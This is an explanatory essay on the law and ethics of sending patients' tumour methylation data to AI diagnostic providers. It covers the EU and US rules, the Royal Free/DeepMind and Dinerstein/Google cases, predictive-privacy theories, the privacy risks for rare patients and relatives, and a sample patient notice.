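The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and companies that hold health data to supply some of it to public bodies. These bodies can then permit researchers and developers to use the data in a secure environment, including to train and test algorithms. The regulation forbids users to identify patients or to use the data for decisions about patients' jobs or insurance, and patients can opt out. Most of these provisions apply from March 2029, and those on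 genetic and epigenomic data from March 2031. A provider that has become a controller of thousands of uploaded profiles may then have to share them.

### Where US law stops

HIPAA stops protecting results that patients move to an app whose developer does not work for a hospital or insurer. In November 2026 HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule that will make such transfers more common. Hospitals will have 15 days to answer a request for records, half the previous limit, and must send electronic records to a patient's health app for free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*).

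A patient who puts a tumour report into a general chatbot or a health tracker relies on laws other than HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission can act against an app that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. A few states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires consent for many uses of health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. The GDPR has no boundary like HIPAA's, because an app that handles health data is a controller like any other.

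The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse cover, and stops employers with at least 15 staff from using it in employment decisions. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Some states, including Florida, restrict life insurers' use of genetic information.

The act protects relatives more clearly than the patient. Its definition of a person's genetic information includes diseases in the family, so a health insurer may not use a sister's SHH medulloblastoma against her brother, even though he has not been tested. In most states, a life insurer may ask about her tumour and charge him more, although he is unlikely to carry the mutation. The act offers the sister little help because she already has the disease. She depends instead on disability law at work and on the Affordable Care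 Act, which bars health insurers from charging more for existing illnesses.

### One tumour profile under both systems

Suppose a child has a brain tumour removed. The hospital gives the sample a random code, uploads the two raw files to a company abroad, and gets back "medulloblastoma, SHH" with 184 scores. The company runs the classifier on rented servers and wants to keep the files. The table compares a hospital in Munich that uses a US company with a hospital in Boston that uses a German one.

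| Question | Munich hospital, US company | Boston hospital, German company |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law protect the file at the hospital? | Yes, as health and genetic data | Yes, as protected health information |
| What is the company? | A processor | A business associate in US law and a processor in EU law |
| Does the code take the file outside the law? | Never for the hospital; perhaps for the company | Only if the hospital meets the de-identification standard |
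| Must the hospital tell the family about the company? | Yes, at least what kind of recipient it is | No |
| May the file go abroad? | Only if the company meets the German cloud rules | Yes, with an agreement |
| May the company train on the file? | Only with its own legal basis | Only if the agreement allows it, or allows the company to de-identify the file |

The Munich hospital's main problem is the German cloud rule. If the company has no establishment in Germany, the hospital can't use it, however good its encryption or contract. If it has one, the company still needs the C5 report and membership of the Data Privacy Framework, because the adequacy decision covers only members. The hospital could try to argue that coded files aren't personal data for the company, so the rule doesn't apply. The SRB ruling gives this argument little support, since the Court judged the SRB's own duties from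 the viewpoint of the party with the key. Installing the classifier on the hospital's own computers avoids the question. A hospital in Dublin, with no such cloud rule, could use the same company under the standard clauses if its check of US law was satisfactory.

The Boston hospital can start more easily but has fewer guarantees later. It can sign a business associate agreement and upload the files the same day. To rely on de-identification instead, it has to remove the scan date or hire an expert, who must consider the genetic variants in the file. The family may never learn which company had the profile, because HIPAA's right to a list of disclosures doesn't cover those made for treatment.

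The GDPR applies to processors established in the EU wherever the patients live, so the German company must protect the Boston child's file as securely as a Munich child's. If the file is personal data for the company, sending the label back to Boston is an export of personal data under EU law. One version of the standard clauses covers this case, in which a processor returns data to a controller abroad. When the Boston laboratory matches the code to the child's name and files the report, the label and all 184 scores are protected health information, whatever their status was in Germany.

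## Deciding what patients should be told and who bears the risk

Health data laws can allow a hospital to send a child's tumour profile to a company the family has never heard of. EU data protection law doesn't require consent to use a patient's data for a diagnosis, and HIPAA doesn't require a US hospital to tell patients which companies it uses. Patients may still have good reasons to want to know who receives their data, and sometimes to refuse to share it.

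### Agreeing to a test and agreeing to reuse

Hospitals have long sent difficult samples to outside laboratories, so a patient who agrees to a diagnosis can expect other specialists to be involved. An AI provider that classifies a sample, returns the result and deletes the file does much the same job. Keeping the file to build the next version of its model is different, because the patient's diagnosis doesn't depend on it. Agreeing to the test is therefore weak evidence that the patient agrees to the file being reused.

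The case for reusing patient data is unusually strong for brain tumours. Shared profiles let the Heidelberg group recognise tumour types that no single hospital would have found easily. Everyone diagnosed with the classifier benefits from earlier patients' records, and might owe later patients the same help if the burden is small. Asking permission slows the collection of cases. If only half the patients agreed to share, the Heidelberg platform would need 5.8 years instead of 2.9 to collect ten cases of a typical rare subclass.

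The first objection is that the training patients bear the risk while future patients and the company get the benefit. A family that has just received a brain tumour diagnosis is badly placed to weigh those risks and benefits, and a child can't consent but may object as an adult. Deleting a patient's file later doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Even if patients owe something to future patients, they don't obviously owe it to a company, though a hospital could ask the company for something in return, such as free tests for children.

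These arguments mostly concern whether to ask patients. They give a hospital little reason to keep patients uninformed, as happened at the Royal Free.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs three London hospitals, agreed to send patient records to Google. Google's AI company DeepMind was building Streams, an app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The Court of Appeal sets out the facts in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024). The records identified about 1.6 million people and included test results and some free-text notes. None of these patients knew about the transfer at the time. The trust also did not use the legal procedure that lets the NHS share confidential records without consent in certain circumstances.

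The contract let the companies use the data for more than patient care. Yet DeepMind designed the app with made-up data, and according to Google's evidence, safety testing used the records of only 200 to 300 patients. The claimant in the later lawsuit disputed that figure, and the Court of Appeal didn't need to settle it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law and found, among other things, that it had not adequately informed patients (*Royal Free*, 2017). DeepMind accepted that it had got things wrong, and the trust signed an undertaking to fix its data handling. The trust's doctors had already begun using Streams in February 2017, and the trust had stopped using it entirely by January 2023.

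Solicitors who audited Streams for the trust concluded in 2018 that testing the app counted as direct care, so the trust had not breached its duty of confidence. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of NHS patients' information, disagreed. In its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019*, the ICO closed the case and accepted that safe testing had required large volumes of data, but it criticised the audit for focusing on the clinician's conscience rather than on what patients expected.

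That disagreement matters for any provider that wants to learn from its uploads. Running a child's sample through a classifier is plainly direct care, but in the Guardian's view, using the same sample to test the next version is not, even if the doctors mean well.

Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. In this kind of action, every member of the group needs a realistic claim, so the judge considered the weakest case she could imagine, a person whose record showed only a brief, trivial visit that they had already made public. She decided that this claim would fail and struck out the whole action, and the Court of Appeal upheld her decision in December 2024. BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* (2025) quotes the court's remark that this kind of action is "always going to be very difficult to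 bring". But the court stressed it was not ruling on individual patients' claims, and both sides accepted that some might succeed if they were still in time.

### Dinerstein and Google

The University of Chicago was more careful when it shared patient records with Google for a project to predict patients' future health problems. The records covered all adults treated at its hospital from January 2010 to June 2016. According to a case summary from the legal research service Midpage (2023), the university removed direct identifiers but left the dates in, and its contract barred Google from identifying anyone.

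Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, sued Google and the university. He argued that Google could identify him by combining the dates in his records with location data from his phone apps. He also argued that the university had broken its promise of confidentiality and profited from his records. However, on admission he had signed a form that acknowledged possible research uses and said he would not be paid.

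Judge Pallmeyer dismissed the case in 2020. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) called her decision mixed because it took a fairly generous view of who may bring a privacy lawsuit. The appeals court took a narrower view. Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) explains that a plaintiff in a US federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and the judges found that Dinerstein hadn't. Google had promised not to identify patients and, according to Midpage, had not tried to. The judges treated the risk that it would do so later as speculative.

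Neither appeal court decided whether the hospital should have asked its patients. Both ruled on who may sue and for what, so providers shouldn't read the rulings as approval. A signed admission form is also weak evidence that a patient would accept a particular research project. Dinerstein had acknowledged research in general, then objected when he learned that the researcher was Google.

### Whether a prediction can violate privacy

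Dinerstein feared that Google would attach his name to his record. Some philosophers think that a company can violate a person's privacy without seeing that person's record. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, describes how this works on Facebook. If a few per cent of users state their sexual orientation, the company can train a model on their data and estimate everyone else's orientation, including that of people who chose not to disclose it.

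Mühlhoff defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about you without your knowledge or against your will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Even an accurate prediction can be a violation. A model learns how often something is true of people like you, so treating you as a definite case is a guess, a step he calls crossing the "prediction gap". Individual consent doesn't solve this, because data from people who share it can be used to make predictions about people who didn't. He therefore wants groups and communities to hold rights over data collectively, and wants the law to restrict even anonymous data.

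Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose something milder. Before drawing a high-risk inference, such as one that invades privacy or that is hard to verify but feeds into an important decision, an organisation would have to justify three things:

1. why it is acceptable to draw inferences from these data;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
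3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right that would let people challenge unreasonable inferences about them. They accept that it would have to be balanced against trade secrets and the freedom to run a business. The legal gap they describe has since narrowed, because the EU's Court of Justice extended the protection of sensitive data to facts that somebody could deduce.

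In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) argues that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys have failed, which Smith didn't realise he was revealing. If Tom has wronged Smith, he has done so merely by thinking, and Mainz doubts that a thought can violate a right. Whether acting on the inference, for example by discriminating, violates a right is a separate question.

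These views disagree about a case involving the brother of a girl with SHH medulloblastoma. Suppose an insurer reads her file, concludes that he has Li-Fraumeni syndrome and charges him more. The insurer is probably wrong, since his chance of having the syndrome is about 3%. For Mühlhoff, this violates the brother's privacy whether or not the guess is right. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, the insurer's inference fails because it is unreliable. If the insurer priced the 3% risk correctly, it would still have to explain why his sister's tumour is an acceptable basis for his premium. Mainz would ask how the insurer got the file. If someone leaked it, the leak is the privacy violation. If the sister disclosed her illness legitimately, the inference doesn't violate the brother's privacy, though he might have a discrimination complaint.

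Mühlhoff's definition seems too broad for medicine, because it would cover a chest X-ray model that finds a nodule nobody asked about. The model predicts personal information without the patient's knowledge, and the patient is treated differently as a result, possibly in a way that saves their life. Mainz's principle is too narrow, since it is hard to see why opening someone's locked safe is wrong if calculating its contents just as reliably is fine.

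But Mainz makes an exception. If Tom had asked about the dialysis knowing what he could infer from it, and knowing that Smith didn't realise this and would mind, he might have obtained the information by deception. Providers know that a methylation file can reveal far more than a tumour type, but most patients don't. A provider that collects files for diagnosis while planning to extract other facts may therefore fail even Mainz's test. All three positions give providers reason to tell patients which inferences they will draw, and to draw no others.

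### Rare patients and the cost of protecting them

Patients who are unusual in the training data tend to be the easiest to recognise from a model's scores. Knolle and colleagues point out that other research has found diagnostic models are often also less accurate for under-represented groups. They worry about a vicious cycle in which people from these groups trust medical AI less, contribute fewer records and become even rarer in the data. Some of these differences could go unnoticed because human experts can't readily tell the groups apart, for example from a chest X-ray.

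Adding noise during training protects the privacy of patients with rare tumours whose data trained the model, but it can also make the model worse at recognising those tumours. These patients already have a diagnosis and gain little if the model improves, while the next patient with the same tumour depends on the model's accuracy.

Suppose that protective training cut the share of cases in a rare subclass that a tumour classifier recognises from 90% to 60%. At the Heidelberg platform's rate, a subclass that accounts for one case in 4,300 turns up between three and four times a year, so the model would miss about one more patient each year. The 41 or so people in that subclass whose data trained the model would be harder to identify as training patients. But an attacker would already need their tumour profiles, which show that they had a tumour. For this classifier, accuracy should take priority,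 with other safeguards for the training patients.

The balance shifts when a patient's presence in the training data reveals a diagnosis. In *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Knolle imagines a person who recovered from cancer years ago and applies for private supplementary insurance. The insurer learns that a tumour model was trained on this person's data and raises the premium, and the customer never finds out why. His colleague Daniel Rueckert calls the exposure they measured "not a tolerable risk."

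Knolle and colleagues recommend that developers report the privacy risk for each patient, question whether they need the extra performance of a larger model, and work out what an attacker would learn from knowing that a patient's data was used in training. They also recommend protecting vulnerable models with differential privacy, strict access control, or both.

These recommendations only partly resolve the dilemma. Georgios Kaissis, another of the researchers, says in the press release that differential privacy doesn't affect the model's calculations, which is more optimistic than the accuracy losses measured on small datasets would suggest. Access control doesn't reduce accuracy, so it makes sense to start there when a group is small and its diagnosis matters. Collecting more records from the group could improve both accuracy and privacy, but only if its members are willing to share them.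 Patients with the rare disease should be among those who decide, since people like them bear both the loss of accuracy and the risk to privacy.

### Relatives and the right not to know

Information about one patient can expose a relative who never consented. Munch and Mainz call such links "privacy dependencies" in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*. In genetics, these dependencies raise a further problem, because the relative may not want the information.

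Many people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to find out whether they will develop it. In the UK, fewer than one in five people with a 50% risk take the predictive test. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine protects this choice by requiring doctors to respect a person's wish not to know about their own health. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued in 2001 that refusing information you need for a decision makes you less autonomous. In 2004, the philosopher Roberto Andorno answered such criticism by arguing that the right not to know is part of autonomy, since people should decide for themselves what to learn.

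The case for telling people is stronger when they can act on the information. In a Canadian and US study of 89 people with inherited TP53 mutations, 89% of those who had regular scans and blood tests were alive after five years, compared with 60% of those who did not. Participants chose whether to have the tests, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. No treatment for Huntington's disease has comparable evidence yet.

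A right not to know is also hard to exercise. A doctor who asks a patient's brother whether he wants to hear about a family risk has already told him that there may be one. Doctors should ask before the test, when the question applies to every patient and reveals nothing. Even then, the parents of a child with SHH medulloblastoma can't entirely avoid learning about their own possible risk. Radiotherapy is particularly dangerous for people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, so the child's doctors need the TP53 result, and if it is positive, the parents learn that one of them may carry the mutation.

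Doctors sometimes face the reverse problem, when a patient wants to keep a result from relatives. In an English case, a man with Huntington's disease refused to let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter about his diagnosis. She later found out, tested positive and sued. In 2020 the High Court ruled that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, but that they had done so and reached a reasonable decision. That duty belongs to clinicians who know the family, so a provider that spots a familial label should report it to the hospital and never contact relatives itself.

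### What patients say

Surveys consistently find that people trust hospitals and universities with their data more than companies, though the size of the gap varies. Ravi Aggarwal and colleagues at Imperial College London surveyed 408 patients in the waiting areas of a UK teaching hospital for a 2021 paper. About 78% were comfortable sharing health data with the NHS and 66% with universities, but only 26% with commercial organisations such as technology companies. The investment firm Rock Health surveyed 4,000 American adults in 2018 and found that 72% would share health data with their doctor and 11% with a technology company.

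Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford got very different answers the same year from 771 people who had taken part in clinical trials. Of these, 93% were likely to share their data with university scientists and 82% with scientists at for-profit companies. These people had already volunteered for research and were asked about scientists rather than technology companies, and both differences would raise the figure.

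How patients learn about a use of their data also affects whether they accept it. Patients in England can opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning, and more than a million did so in June 2021, after publicity about a plan to collect general practitioners' records centrally. Many of them might have agreed to the plan if somebody had explained it earlier.

These surveys asked about sharing data in general or for research, so they are weak evidence of what patients think when a company runs one test for their hospital and returns the result. Many people may see that as ordinary care. The surveys are better evidence that patients should be asked separately about a company reusing their data.

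### A notice in plain words

A notice about a tumour methylation test should not include the common reassurances that the patient's data file is anonymous or encrypted. The file is not anonymous, because it contains enough genetic variants to single out a person. It is usually encrypted, but saying so is misleading because an ordinary provider has to decrypt the file to classify it.

The notice below is for a fictional hospital and company. A hospital that can't complete a similar notice because it doesn't know how long the provider keeps files or who can open them should find out before it sends any samples.

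> To find out what type of tumour you have, we will send data from your sample to Example Diagnostics, a company in Germany. Its computers compare your data with data from thousands of other tumours and send us the most likely type, but your doctors make the diagnosis. We replace your name with a code and keep the key to the code. The data include some of your genetic information, so someone who already had your DNA record might be able to tell that they are yours. Six members of the company's staff can open your data. The company deletes the data after 30 days and may not use them for anything else unless you agree. You can choose to let the company keep your data to improve the test, which could help people with rare tumours. Your care will be the same either way. If you change your mind, the company will delete your data, but it can't undo changes already made to the test using them. The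 result sometimes suggests that a patient's relatives have a higher risk of cancer. We would like to know now whether you would want to be told. If we need this information to treat you safely, we will talk to you about it first. If anyone sees your data who shouldn't, we will tell you.
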